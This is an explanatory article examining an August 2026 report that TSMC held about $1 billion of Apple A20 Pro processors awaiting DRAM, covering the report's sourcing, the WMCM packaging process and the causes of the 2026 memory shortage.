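# The August 2026 report that $1 billion of Apple A20 Pro chips was waiting at TSMC for memory

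## The August 2026 report and the claims to be checked

On 5 August 2026 the journalist Tim Culpan reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was holding around $1 billion of unfinished A20 Pro processors, which Apple wanted for the iPhones it would launch in September. According to Culpan, TSMC could not finish the chips because the memory that goes into the same package had not arrived. Technology sites repeated the story within a day, and on 10 August Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, disputed it. The stockpile remains disputed, but Apple has confirmed the memory shortage. Culpan's *Inside Apple's Chipflation Dilemma* (Culpium, 2026) quotes Tim Cook, speaking as chief executive in June, complaining of "less supply" and "huge price increases".

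Apple designs the A20 Pro and TSMC manufactures it, as TSMC does Apple's other custom chips, which Charlton (2026) notes in *Apple Chip Supplier TSMC Approves $1 Billion AI Investment*. TSMC makes hundreds of chips together on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. Each chip is called a die, both before and after a saw cuts it from the wafer. The phone also needs DRAM, the working memory that holds the programs and data in use. DRAM comes from different factories and mostly from different companies. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* names Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as the three major manufacturers.

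Packaging connects the finished processor and memory dies to each other, gives them external connections, and encloses them. Only then can the contract manufacturers, chiefly Foxconn and BYD, mount the processor on the phone's main circuit board and build the phone. If a camera or a screen runs short, the other parts wait at the assembler. Culpan reported that the processors were waiting one stage earlier, inside TSMC.

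### Culpan's newsletter

Culpan writes the newsletter Culpium from Taipei. He was a technology reporter at Bloomberg from 2006 to 2016 and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion until 2024, and he has lived in Taiwan for 25 years, according to Ghost Island Media, a podcast producer that interviewed him in 2026. When he relaunched Culpium after a break, he promised readers exclusive news and investigations "drawing on public and non-public sources of information". Earlier in 2026, according to the Culpium article on memory costs, he reported that Apple was fighting for room in TSMC's factories and that TSMC had almost sold out two years of N2, the 2-nanometer manufacturing process it uses for the A20 Pro. A reporter with that record probably has sources in the supply chain, but this is weak evidence for any single number.

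Culpium published the August story as *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch*. ("Ultra" was the press's name for Apple's first foldable phone.) Eastmoney's Chinese financial news item *因DRAM缺货 台积电10亿美元苹果处理器无法封装* (2026) dates the story to 5 August. Cult of Mac's *Apple faces iPhone 18 Pro DRAM shortage weeks before launch* dates it to Wednesday of that week, which is the same day.

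In the opening paragraphs, which anyone could read, Culpan attributed the news to "my sources" without giving their names or employers. He wrote that, with less than six weeks before the expected launch, assemblers were working with Apple to rush shipments of DRAM, most of which Apple buys from Micron and some from SK Hynix and Samsung. A line under the headline described processor wafers "on the shelves awaiting packaging". The dollar figure appeared only in the section for subscribers (signing up was free at the time), along with the names of the assemblers and factories, TSMC's inventories and Apple's production projections.

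The figure reached a wider public through people who quoted or paraphrased Culpan's subscriber text. The most useful source is Christoffel's 9to5Mac article, *iPhone 18 Pro could have limited availability right after launch*, which reproduces the key passage. In that passage, Culpan wrote that production of the A20 Pro was going well, "with good volume and yields, I am told", but that wafers were piling up for lack of DRAM, leaving TSMC with "around $1 billion of Apple processors".

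Culpan used "I am told" in the sentence about volume and yields, but not for the $1 billion. Perhaps a source gave him the figure and he didn't repeat the attribution, or perhaps he worked it out himself. MacRumors took the second view in *Apple Scrambling to Secure Memory Ahead of iPhone 18 Pro Launch*, writing that Culpan "estimates" the amount. That reading has some support from TechSpot and the Gulf technology site tbreak, which both connected the stockpile to a second-quarter rise in TSMC's inventory. tbreak also wrote that Culpan had read the quarterly results as evidence of the stockpile. Kuo seems to have understood the argument the same way, judging from the post reproduced in MacTrast's *DRAM Shortage Spurs Apple to Cut Back on Its 2026 Hardware Shipments* (2026).

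The reliability of the $1 billion figure depends partly on its source. Someone inside TSMC or Apple could know how many A20 Pro wafers were in storage, but TSMC's published accounts don't show the number because they combine Apple's wafers with those of other customers.

### What other outlets added

None of the outlets that carried the story named a second source who had seen the wafers or confirmed the $1 billion figure, so their coverage of the stockpile amounts to a single report.

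TechSpot passed on the most detail. It reported that two TSMC factories, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, make the N2 wafers, and that packaging has a pilot line in Longtan, with the main work due to move to Chiayi. It also reported that BYD and Foxconn divide the assembly, and that the plan is for about 200 million phones over the life of the generation, less than 10% of them foldables. Much of this matches the topics Culpan had listed as reserved for subscribers, and TechSpot credited the assembly details to his sources.

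Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* related the story to the wider memory market, where the big manufacturers had reportedly sold their capacity through 2027. TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM*, published on 10 August, mostly explained why the new packaging would leave processors waiting for memory. Both compared the planned 200 million phones with 245 million for the iPhone 17 range in 2025, and TechRadar concluded that there "isn't much room for error". The comparison is poor because the first number is a production plan for the whole life of a generation, while the second is a count of phones shipped in a calendar year that was mostly over before the iPhone 17 went on sale.

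MacRumors added a remark from outside Culpan's report. On Apple's earnings call of 30 July, Cook had spoken of "very significant constraints currently, with limited flexibility in the supply chain". As tbreak pointed out, Cook also blamed demand that had exceeded Apple's forecasts for chips made on the most advanced processes. The remark therefore supports a general picture of tight supply, but memory may be only part of what Cook had in mind.

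DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, would be the most likely of the group to have its own contacts. Its story, Wang (2026), *Apple scrambles to secure DRAM*, appeared on the afternoon of 6 August, the day after Culpan's. Wang valued the processors at "about US$1 billion" and used "reportedly" in both the headline and the opening sentence. Papers use that word to mark a claim they are relaying.

### Where the accounts differ

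The story changed a little as other outlets reported it, as in TweakTown's *$1 billion in TSMC chips for Apple's new iPhone 18* and Brecher's (2026) article for Notebookcheck, *DRAM shortage for millions of Apple A20 Pro threatens launch*.

| Account | What was waiting | Amount | Packaging process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpan, as quoted by Christoffel | wafers; "Apple processors" | around $1 billion | WMCM |
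| Tom's Hardware | wafers, for the A20 Pro and the C2 | around $1 billion | WMCM |
| TechSpot | wafers with A20 Pro dies | around $1 billion | WMCM |
| TechRadar | "finished A20 Pro wafers" | roughly $1 billion | WMCM |
| MacRumors | "unpackaged processors" | around $1 billion | not named |
| Cult of Mac | "finished processors" | roughly $1 billion | "a new wafer-level process" |
| TweakTown | "finished A20 chips" | over $1 billion | InFO-PoP |
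| Brecher | A20 Pro processors | over $1 billion | not named |

Culpan used both "wafers" and "chips", and the two are compatible because the dies on a wafer can be complete as silicon but not yet packaged. "Finished processors" is misleading, since a finished processor could go straight to Foxconn. The wording also affects what the $1 billion would mean. It could be based on TSMC's cost for processed wafers or on the higher price Apple pays for packaged processors. In the quoted passage, Culpan doesn't say which, or how many chips there were. The "millions" in Brecher's headline and the "millions of chips" VietNamNet described are plausible for an iPhone launch, but calculating the number of chips from the dollar value requires a price per chip, which nobody supplied.

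"Over" $1 billion has no support in that passage. Culpan wrote "around", which allows for somewhat less as well as somewhat more.

Only Tom's Hardware mentioned the C2, Apple's modem, which connects a phone to the mobile network. If the stockpile included modems, the A20 Pro's share would be less than $1 billion. But the passage Christoffel reproduced concerns only the A20 Pro, so it is safer to leave the C2 out.

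The most important difference is the packaging process. Culpan named WMCM (Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module), a new TSMC process that places processor and memory in one package. TweakTown named InFO-PoP, TSMC's earlier method for iPhone processors, in which a separate memory package sits on top of the processor package. TweakTown also wrote "A20" where Culpan wrote "A20 Pro", which may explain the mix-up. Apple planned a plain A20 for the cheaper iPhone 18, and Saleem reported a rumour in *Apple A20 Chip Likely To Miss Out On New WMCM Packaging Tech* that this chip would keep the older packaging. The stockpile report concerns the A20 Pro, so WMCM is the process to examine.

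Culpan's passage supports only the claim that TSMC cannot complete the package, or send it on, until the memory is there. MacRumors embellished this in a second article on 6 August, *iPhone 18 Pro and Foldable iPhone Could Sell Out Fast* (2026), writing that Apple cannot stockpile finished dies and add DRAM when it becomes available. TechRadar made the same point at greater length. But if processed wafers were waiting at TSMC for memory, then Apple can stockpile dies and have DRAM added later.

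### Four claims

Taken apart, the report comes to this:

1. TSMC cannot finish an A20 Pro without having the DRAM in hand.
2. DRAM for phones was in short supply in the summer of 2026.
3. About $1 billion of Apple processors was waiting at TSMC for that DRAM.
4. The new iPhones would be hard to get in the weeks after launch.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, though people tended to accept or reject them as a package. MacRumors' *Apple Cutting Back 2026 Hardware Shipments Due to Memory Shortage* (2026) reported that Kuo agreed memory was short but denied that any such stockpile had built up. These positions are consistent because a company that knows its memory will arrive late or in small amounts can order fewer processors to match, so that no wafers pile up however severe the shortage.

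For the same reason, we can't tell from the launch whether the stockpile existed. If buyers waited weeks for their phones, a DRAM shortage would explain the delay whether TSMC had $1 billion of processors in stock or had never made them. If phones were plentiful, TSMC might still have had wafers waiting in early August and received the memory soon afterwards. TweakTown said, without giving a source, that packaging takes about two weeks, and by that figure a mid-August delivery would have left time before a September launch. Confirming the $1 billion figure would require evidence from TSMC's accounts or from people who knew what it had in stock.

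Culpan's forecast of thin supply was mild. He wrote that Apple and its assemblers "remain confident that they can meet initial demand", but that they were worried about the period just after, when waiting times for online orders might lengthen and shops might run out. TechSpot and MobileSyrup's *iPhone 18 Pro could be in short supply soon after launch* both kept this qualification, and TechRadar said outright that nobody expected the launch to be delayed.

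Some coverage went further than the report. Brecher raised the possibility of "a delayed launch" and said in the headline that the shortage threatened the launch. PhoneArena's *iPhone 18 Pro's ambitious A20 Pro chip is now causing problems* stated as fact that final production "is being delayed". MacRumors first wrote only that late processors could compress the assemblers' schedules, but its second article said that the backlog "will delay" assembly. Readers who remember the story as a prediction of a late iPhone are remembering these versions. Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro and its foldable, the iPhone Duo, on 9 September, according to iFixit's *iPhone 18 Pro*.

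## How the A20 Pro is packaged with its memory, and where it can be held up

The order of the packaging steps determines whether TSMC can finish an A20 Pro without DRAM. For about a decade, TSMC built a complete package around the iPhone's processor, and the memory went on top at the end. In the A20 Pro, the memory sits beside the processor inside one package, so TSMC needs it sooner.

### The older method: InFO-PoP

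TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes Integrated Fan-Out Package-on-Package (InFO-PoP) as a way of integrating a smartphone's system-on-chip with DRAM. A system-on-chip, or SoC, is a die that combines the central processor with graphics and other functions, as Apple's iPhone processors do. The layering is visible when older phones are taken apart. iFixit's *iPhone 17 Pro Chip ID*, a list of the parts on that phone's circuit boards, shows the A19 Pro under a separate Samsung package with 12 GB of LPDDR5X, the low-power type of DRAM in recent phones. iFixit's *iPhone 16 Pro Chip ID* shows a Micron memory package over the A18 Pro.

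In outline, the process goes like this:

1. TSMC finishes a wafer of processor dies and tests each die with fine electrical probes. Work can stop here, with the wafers in storage.
2. A saw cuts the wafer into dies. Work can stop here too.
3. A machine picks out the good dies and sets them face up on a temporary disc, the carrier, where TSMC has already grown rows of copper posts.
4. TSMC covers everything with molding compound, a resin that sets hard, and grinds the surface back until the contacts of the dies and the ends of the posts are exposed. The dies are now embedded in a new disc.
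5. On that surface TSMC builds the redistribution layer, which is thin copper wiring in a few levels of insulating plastic, and adds solder balls that will later join the package to the phone's circuit board.
6. TSMC removes the carrier, tests the packages and cuts the disc into separate pieces. Work can stop here, with a complete lower package in hand.
7. The memory maker's DRAM package, already enclosed and tested, goes on top. Solder connects it to the copper posts, and through them to the processor.

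"Fan-out" refers to the redistribution layer, copper wiring that spreads a processor die's contacts over an area wider than the die. Without it, the contacts would be too small and too close together for a circuit board. TSMC reported that products with a redistribution layer on the back of the package went into volume production in 2025. Wiring there means the memory's connections can sit above the die as well as around its edges.

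Only the last step requires DRAM, so TSMC could keep molding, wiring, cutting and testing lower packages for weeks without any memory chips. Some packaging lines attach the upper package before they cut the disc. On those lines, whole discs rather than loose packages would wait for memory, but memory would still be the last component added.

### WMCM

Less information is available about WMCM. TSMC's annual report lists the packaging technologies the company advanced in 2025, including InFO-PoP and several for data-center processors, but not WMCM. This account of its steps therefore relies on Apple's description, analyst and press reports, and how TSMC's related processes work.

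The process most similar to WMCM is probably CoWoS, which TSMC uses to join AI processors to HBM, a type of stacked DRAM. Culpan called WMCM roughly "CoWoS for mobile", a phrase that TechSpot's *Apple's A20 Pro production is going smoothly, except DRAM supply is bottlenecking* (2026) repeated. In CoWoS, the processor and memory sit side by side on a shared connecting layer called an interposer. The interposer can be a slab of silicon, but in TSMC's CoWoS-R version it consists of several redistribution layers.

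Before launch, 9to5Mac reported that GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu expected something similar for the iPhone. According to that report, WMCM joins the SoC and DRAM at the wafer level, before they are cut into individual units, without a separate interposer.

"Wafer-level" has misled people here. MacRumors' *A20 Chips in iPhone 18 Models Again Rumored to Feature New Design* (2025) took it to mean that the memory would be on the same wafer as the processor "rather than sitting adjacent to the chip". That can't be right, since DRAM comes from other companies' factories on other wafers. The wafer in question is the disc that TSMC assembles from dies it has already cut out. (One commenter under the article worked out that the new method would more likely put the two side by side, and was correct.)

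The most likely sequence is the following, though TSMC has a choice of order in the middle:

1. TSMC finishes and tests the processor wafers, exactly as before. Work can stop here.
2. A saw cuts them into dies. Work can stop here.
3. TSMC builds a redistribution layer on a carrier, with no dies on it yet. In principle work can stop here as well.
4. A machine places a processor die and its memory next to each other on the wiring, over and over across the disc. This is the first step that needs DRAM, and the place where a shortage would hold up the line.
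5. Molding compound fills the gaps and fixes everything in position.
6. TSMC removes the carrier, adds solder balls, tests the packages and cuts the disc apart. Finished packages can wait here, for instance if the phone's other parts are late.

The redistribution layer still carries signals and power down to the circuit board, but it now also carries the traffic between the processor and the memory, which used to run through the copper posts.

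Alternatively, TSMC could keep the order of InFO-PoP, placing the processor and memory together, molding them, and building the wiring last. TSMC's annual report gives slight evidence for wiring first. According to the report, fine-pitch copper bumps for flip-chip packaging on 2-nanometer silicon entered volume production in 2025, and flip-chip means mounting a die face down on wiring that already exists. But the report doesn't connect those bumps with WMCM or Apple, and TSMC has other 2-nanometer customers. The order hardly matters for the shortage, because either way the memory has to be there before molding.

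### What the launch confirmed

In its September launch announcement, Apple (2026) confirmed the layout, describing packaging "inspired by M-series Apple silicon" (the processors in its Macs) that puts the die "side by side with the memory". TechSpot's launch coverage identified this as the change from InFO-PoP to WMCM, the process Culpan had named in August.

The physical evidence from the phones so far concerns the cooling and the die more than the package. *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye* (Chamberlain, 2026), iFixit's teardown of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, found a much larger cooling system than before. This fits Apple's description but doesn't prove it, since Apple could have enlarged the cooling without moving the memory.

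Schilling reported in *Apple A20 Pro* (2026), an article in the German hardware magazine Hardwareluxx, that the A20 Pro's die is the same size as the A19 Pro's, although Apple has put more into it. The file name of the article's picture includes the figures 8.00 × 12.35 × 0.67, presumably in millimeters, which would give the die an area of 98.8 mm². That is close to the 98.6 mm² that Notebookcheck's *Apple A19 Pro die shot showcases smaller profile chip* (2025) gave for the older die. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 650 complete dies of that size, before subtracting defective ones.

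Apple's announcement of the A20 Pro refers to a single silicon die, which is as large as the old one, so Apple does not appear to have used the new packaging to split up the processor. Much of the excitement before launch was about such a split. Wccftech wrote that WMCM would let Apple combine separate dies for the CPU, the GPU (graphics processor) and the Neural Engine (Apple's AI circuitry) in one package. AppleInsider expected Apple to mix and match small dies and waste less silicon.

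A leak from just before launch also placed the CPU and GPU together on one die. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026), a user of the Chinese social network Weibo reconstructed the layout from the positions of the solder balls and from images of the die. The leaker expected six CPU cores and seven GPU cores, the same numbers Apple announced a few days later. The ability to combine dies may matter for later chips, but the memory is the only separate silicon that the sources describe in this one.

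The A20 Pro probably uses LPDDR5X memory, which matters for the August story because a shortage of LPDDR5X would be unlikely to delay a processor that used something else. *Leaked A20 Pro Image Hints at iPhone 18 Pro Performance Gains* (MacRumors, 2026) had relayed a claim that Apple would move to LPDDR6, the next generation. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) instead lists 12 GB of LPDDR5X, running at 9,600 million transfers per second over a 96-bit connection. At 12 bytes per transfer, that gives a bandwidth of 115.2 gigabytes per second. Low End Mac, which published the list, is an enthusiasts' site, but its figures are consistent with the 50% increase in bandwidth that Apple advertised. According to the leak, the connection would grow from 64 bits to 96, which gives 50% more bandwidth if the memory speed is unchanged.

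Reports differ on who made the memory. Culpan reported that most of it came from Micron, with some from SK Hynix and Samsung. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a report in the newspaper Financial News that Apple had moved beyond its earlier reliance on Samsung to include SK Hynix and Kioxia. "Memory" in the second account apparently includes storage, because Kioxia makes flash memory, which keeps files when the power is off. In iFixit's list for the iPhone 17 Pro, Kioxia's part is the 256 GB storage chip. The accounts still disagree about whether Micron or Samsung had the leading role in DRAM.

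Opening one phone wouldn't show how Apple divided its memory orders among suppliers. iFixit found Micron memory in the iPhone 16 Pro it examined and Samsung memory in the iPhone 17 Pro, but each finding identifies the supplier for only that phone. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* said the company would examine the A20 Pro's packaging and memory, along with changes of supplier. An analysis of several phones from different batches would be better evidence than the supplier's name from one phone.

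### What Apple gained and what it risks

Better cooling is the best-supported benefit of no longer stacking the memory on the processor. In a stack, heat leaving through the top of the processor has to pass through the DRAM. Both suffer, because a hot processor has to slow down and hot DRAM has to refresh its contents more often. Without memory on top, Apple could attach the A20 Pro directly to the vapor chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which a liquid evaporates over the hot spot and condenses where it is cooler.

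Apple claims the new phone has up to 40% more sustained performance than the iPhone 17 Pro, according to TechSpot's launch article. The packaging can't account for all of that gain, because the phone also has a processor made on a newer process and a vapor chamber with three times the surface area. Apple gave no figure for the packaging alone.

The new layout probably helped with bandwidth too. Under InFO-PoP, every additional wire to the memory needs a path up through the package, where room for copper posts is limited. Wires that run sideways through a redistribution layer can be finer and closer together. Still, a stacked package with a 96-bit connection isn't impossible, so the 50% increase Apple achieved with WMCM doesn't prove that WMCM was necessary.

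TechRadar gave a different motive in August: Apple reportedly wanted "to fit more DRAM at lower latency" for AI features that run on the phone. Both the increase in DRAM and the lower latency are doubtful. Sokolovsky reports that the A20 Pro has 12 GB, the same amount iFixit listed for the iPhone 17 Pro.

The sources disagree about latency, the delay before data arrives. MacRumors credited the old stacked design with lower latency and lower power consumption, while AppleInsider thought the new design would keep all the speed benefits of the old one. Any difference in latency from longer wiring would be very small. A signal in this kind of wiring travels roughly 15 centimeters in a nanosecond, so an extra centimeter adds about 0.07 nanoseconds, while fetching data from DRAM takes tens of nanoseconds.

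A package without a second package on top should also be thinner, although none of these sources gives a measured height for both designs. Memory that used to sit over the processor now sits next to it, so the new design probably takes up more area on the circuit board. This complicates the claims that it saves space. MacRumors wrote in 2025 that the new chips might take up less room in the phone, and Wccftech wrote that the change would free space for other parts, perhaps a larger battery.

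Apple has taken on two risks in exchange for these gains, and the first is waste. With InFO-PoP, TSMC tests the lower package and the memory maker tests the upper one before the two are joined. WMCM puts the processor and the memory under the same molding compound before anyone can test the finished package. A good die can't be recovered from the hardened resin, so if one part fails, the other has to be scrapped too.

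Suppose, for illustration, that the memory consists of six 16-gigabit dies, or 12 GB in total, and that 1% of dies pass the memory maker's tests but fail after packaging. The chance that all six work is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 94%, so nearly 6% of packages would be lost, along with the good processor in each. The real rate is probably much lower, because memory makers can test dies harder when they know how the dies will be used, and they may deliver the memory as a finished and tested stack.

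In 2026 Apple may have worried more about the opposite loss, since a flaw in the processor or the wiring now wastes scarce memory too. This is one good reason to build the redistribution layer first, because TSMC can then inspect the wiring and avoid placing memory on a defective area.

The second risk is the one in Culpan's story, that the memory has to arrive earlier.

### Could Apple still stockpile processors?

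TechRadar said that WMCM takes away "the option of stockpiling finished dies and adding memory later". Under the older method, it said, TSMC could keep making processor dies, store them, and attach DRAM whenever supply arrived.

This claim is wrong as written. Chip companies routinely keep stocks of unpackaged silicon, called die banks, because a processed wafer keeps well in a sealed container and the owner can decide later how to use it. WMCM doesn't prevent this, because the processor wafer doesn't change while it waits and TSMC has to cut it up before packaging under either method.

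Storing the chips as wafers takes little room. At 650 dies per wafer, a million A20 Pros would fit on about 1,540 wafers if every die worked. The standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so they would need 62 carriers, each about the size of a large microwave oven.

There is a true statement close to the one TechRadar made. Apple has lost the ability to stockpile *packaged* processors without memory. This is how the two methods compare at each point where work can wait:

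| Where work can wait | InFO-PoP | WMCM |
|---|---|---|
| Finished processor wafers | possible without DRAM | possible without DRAM |
| Cut processor dies | possible without DRAM | possible without DRAM |
| Redistribution layer with no dies on it | not part of the process | possible without DRAM, if TSMC builds the wiring first |
| Molded, wired, cut and tested processor package | possible without DRAM | needs DRAM |
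| Processor and memory joined, ready for the circuit board | needs DRAM | needs DRAM |

The important difference is in the fourth row. InFO-PoP saves time because TSMC can do most of the packaging while Apple is still looking for memory. It also gives Apple a more reliable count of usable processors, because a finished lower package has been through its final test, whereas a count of good dies on a wafer doesn't account for later packaging failures.

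Small deliveries of memory do little to delay packaging. TSMC molds a whole disc at a time, so it needs enough memory to fill one. If the finished package has two or three times the area of the processor die, a 300 mm disc holds roughly 200 to 300 packages. That is very few for a phone that sells in the tens of millions, so TSMC can package processors as fast as the memory arrives.

Every iPhone needs DRAM, so over a whole season the number of memory chips limits the number of phones, however TSMC packages the processor. PhoneArena went further than TechRadar and wrongly told readers to blame the limited supply on "the new packaging tech". If the A20 Pro had used InFO-PoP, the same shortage would have left lower packages, instead of wafers, waiting for memory. The new packaging adds some days to the time it takes to finish each phone after its memory arrives.

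A shortage of packaging machines can also hold up wafers. If the Chiayi plant was not ready in August and TSMC still had only its pilot lines in Longtan for WMCM, wafers would have queued for the machines even with plenty of DRAM. TSMC seems unlikely to have relied on pilot lines alone, since they are probably too small to supply a phone about to go on sale around the world. Culpan's sources blamed the memory, and nothing in these accounts contradicts them, but someone who only saw the waiting wafers could not have told which shortage was holding them up.

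### From a DRAM delivery to a finished phone

Once memory reaches TSMC, three stages remain before a phone can ship. First, TSMC packages and tests the processor. An assembler in China, usually Foxconn or BYD, then mounts it on the main circuit board with the other components. Finally, the assembler puts the board, screen, battery and cameras together and tests the phone.

TweakTown says packaging takes two weeks but gives no source, and no other duration has been published for any of these steps. TweakTown thought the A20 Pro used InFO-PoP, so the figure may describe that older process. If so, it mostly covers work that TSMC used to do before the memory arrived. Two weeks is believable as an order of magnitude, because molding, wiring, testing and cutting involve many separate operations and the discs queue for each one.

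The only thing TechSpot and TechRadar say about the board and final assembly is that late processors leave the assemblers less time. A single phone can be assembled quickly, but a factory can make only so many in a day and needs days of production to build up stock for a worldwide launch. The phones then have to be shipped to shops and customers.

Culpan published on 5 August, and Sokolovsky gives 18 September as the release date, which is 44 days later. If packaging takes 14 days, memory that arrived on the day of the report would have become finished processors by 19 August, leaving 30 days for everything else. The table shows the last day on which memory could reach TSMC and still end up in a phone on sale on the release date. It includes a four-week column because the two-week packaging figure is poorly supported, and the numbers of days in the left-hand column are assumptions.

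| Time for both assembly stages and shipping | Latest DRAM arrival if packaging takes 2 weeks | Latest DRAM arrival if packaging takes 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 August | 14 August |
| 14 days | 21 August | 7 August |
| 21 days | 14 August | 31 July |

In five of the six cases, wafers that were waiting on 5 August could still have become phones by the first day of sales if the memory arrived within days. It was already too late in the sixth case, where packaging and assembly were both slow. However, these dates are for the last phone that could be ready in time, and a launch needs a large stock. Each day that memory was late cut a day's output from that stock or forced the assemblers to work faster.

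This fits Culpan's forecast that supply would tighten only after the first orders. Phones for launch day would have depended mostly on memory that TSMC already had by early August. The waiting wafers, if they existed, would have gone mainly into phones for late September and October.

With InFO-PoP, the same late delivery would have caused a shorter delay. TSMC could have finished the lower packages in July. When the memory arrived at the end of August, only soldering and a final test would have remained before the processors went to the assemblers. Based on TweakTown's figure, this would have saved Apple at most about two weeks.

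## Whether phone memory was short, and why

Phone memory was scarce and expensive in the summer of 2026, as price estimates, the memory makers' forecasts and Apple's own accounts all indicate. It is less clear whether Apple had too little for the A20 Pro in particular, because a company as rich as Apple can often buy memory that its rivals can't afford.

### What 12 GB of memory cost

Price reports usually refer to a 12 GB LPDDR5X part, and Sokolovsky lists 12 GB for the A20 Pro. Saleem's *Apple Is In For A Sticker Shock In Q3* collects estimates from three research firms. Sigmaintell put the part at $77.10 in the first quarter of 2026 and $145.90 in the second, a rise of 89%. TechInsights estimated that Apple was paying about $145. SemiAnalysis had reported roughly $10 per gigabyte, or $120 for the part, around the end of the first quarter.

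The price before the shortage is less certain. Sohail, citing the Korea Economic Daily, wrote that the part had risen from $30 "at the beginning of the year" to $70. That year was probably 2025, since $70 is a little below Sigmaintell's figure for early 2026. SemiAnalysis described its $120 as three times the early 2025 price, which would make that price $40. By mid-2026, the part cost between three and a half and five times its early 2025 price.

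| Period | 12 GB of LPDDR5X | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (probable date) | $30 | Korea Economic Daily |
| Later in 2025 (probable date) | $70 | Korea Economic Daily |
| First quarter of 2026 | $77.10 | Sigmaintell |
| Around the end of that quarter | about $120 | SemiAnalysis |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $145.90 | Sigmaintell |
| Mid-2026 | about $145 | TechInsights |

Apple's actual price is confidential, and the estimates don't quite fit together. The gap between $77 and $120 is large for prices only weeks apart. Perhaps buyers had agreed to $77 in January and faced $120 in late March, in which case the rise was less sudden than the 89% jump suggests.

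In *애플, 최대 실적에도 드리운 메모리 공급난*, 박 (2026) reports that a memory expert on a Goldman Sachs conference call expected general-purpose DRAM prices to rise by double-digit percentages in both the third and fourth quarters. If the price of the 12 GB part rose by only 10% each quarter, it would reach about $177 by the end of 2026. This figure is calculated from a forecast for DRAM in general, and nobody has reported it as a price. Saleem added that the brokerage Bernstein didn't expect prices to peak until well into 2027.

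On Apple's earnings call of 30 July, Tim Cook said the company had paid significantly more for memory in the June quarter than in the March quarter and expected to pay more again by September (transcribed in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). He called it a "hundred-year flood" in memory pricing. Leaving out tariff refunds, Apple's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells) fell from 49.3% in the March quarter to 48.1% in the June quarter, and Apple forecast about 46.5% for the September quarter. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, said memory accounted for more than all of each decline, because savings elsewhere offset part of its effect.

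### How AI uses up phone memory

AI demand affects the supply of phone memory in two ways. DRAM makers use factory space for HBM and server memory instead of phone memory, and some AI servers use LPDDR5X, which phones also use.

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis study, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to approach four as the industry moved to HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026. HBM makers stack many dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. The wires take up room on every die, and a single faulty layer can ruin a stack.

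If a manufacturer moves 10 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary memory and gains only a third as many bits in HBM as it lost, so its total memory output falls by almost 7%. Making 4 GB of HBM takes about as much wafer area as making the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone 18 Pro.

Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 7% of the DRAM needed in 2026, equal to nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. These figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand measured in bits. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would use roughly a fifth to a quarter of the industry's DRAM wafers, and if it needs four times as much, more than a quarter.

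The other route is more direct. Nvidia's AI servers contain central processors as well as AI chips. According to Chiam and colleagues, the new processor, Vera, carries 1,536 GB of memory, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. They call this memory DDR, the usual kind in servers, but both processors use LPDDR5X. A reader made the point about Vera in a comment on the Tom's Hardware article, replying to someone who wondered why a DRAM shortage would affect phones. One Vera uses as much memory as 128 iPhone 18 Pros, so a million would use as much as 128 million of the phones, or about 3% of all DRAM demand in 2026 by the study's totals.

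HBM probably accounts for more of the shortage than LPDDR5X in servers, since it takes up so many wafers. But LPDDR5X in servers matters more than its share of DRAM suggests, because server builders and phone makers are bidding for the same kind of chip. Ordinary servers also add to demand, and Chiam and colleagues expected many companies to begin replacing aging ones in 2026.

### Why supply didn't catch up

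High prices should encourage manufacturers to make more phone memory, and by 2026 HBM no longer earned them better margins than ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with those on HBM or even passed them, and Saleem put the operating margin on ordinary DRAM 15% higher. Brecher's explanation for the shortage, that server memory is more lucrative than consumer DRAM, therefore no longer held for HBM.

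The manufacturers couldn't simply switch back because they had already contracted to supply HBM at lower prices. Chiam and colleagues expected the reversal to matter in the next negotiations, for 2027, when AI companies would probably have to pay more for additional HBM. If they did, and the memory makers allocated more wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM would become even scarcer.

New factories couldn't add to the memory supply in time for the iPhone 18 Pro. A company has to put up the building and fit out a cleanroom, the filtered space where chips are made, before it can install the machines. It then needs months of adjustments before enough of the dies work, and each wafer takes weeks or months to produce. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that memory makers were short of cleanroom space, as was TSMC. In a letter that the Office of Senator Schumer (2026) published in July, seven US senators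 described the construction still under way in Indiana, Idaho, New York and Virginia as the largest expansion of American memory production in a generation. Samsung and SK Hynix told investors at the end of that month that they expected the shortage to continue into 2027, 박 reported.

Weaker phone sales would free a little memory. A 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would reduce DRAM demand by only about 3%, according to Chiam and colleagues, who believed that the manufacturers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%. Phone makers were struggling. Samsung's mobile division lost about 700 billion won (roughly $500 million) in the second quarter, 박 reported, even though its parent company is one of the three big memory makers.

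### Apple's suppliers and its spring purchases

Culpan named Micron as Apple's main source of DRAM, but Sohail, citing the Korea Economic Daily, wrote that Samsung had become the largest supplier. Wccftech's *Apple Eyeing A Partnership With Chinese Memory Makers YMTC And CXMT* (2026) also said in February that Apple bought mainly from Samsung. Qi's *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that listed Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix without giving shares. These accounts could all be right if Samsung supplied most of the memory for the iPhone 17 and Micron most of it for the A20 Pro, but no one has published the breakdown by product.

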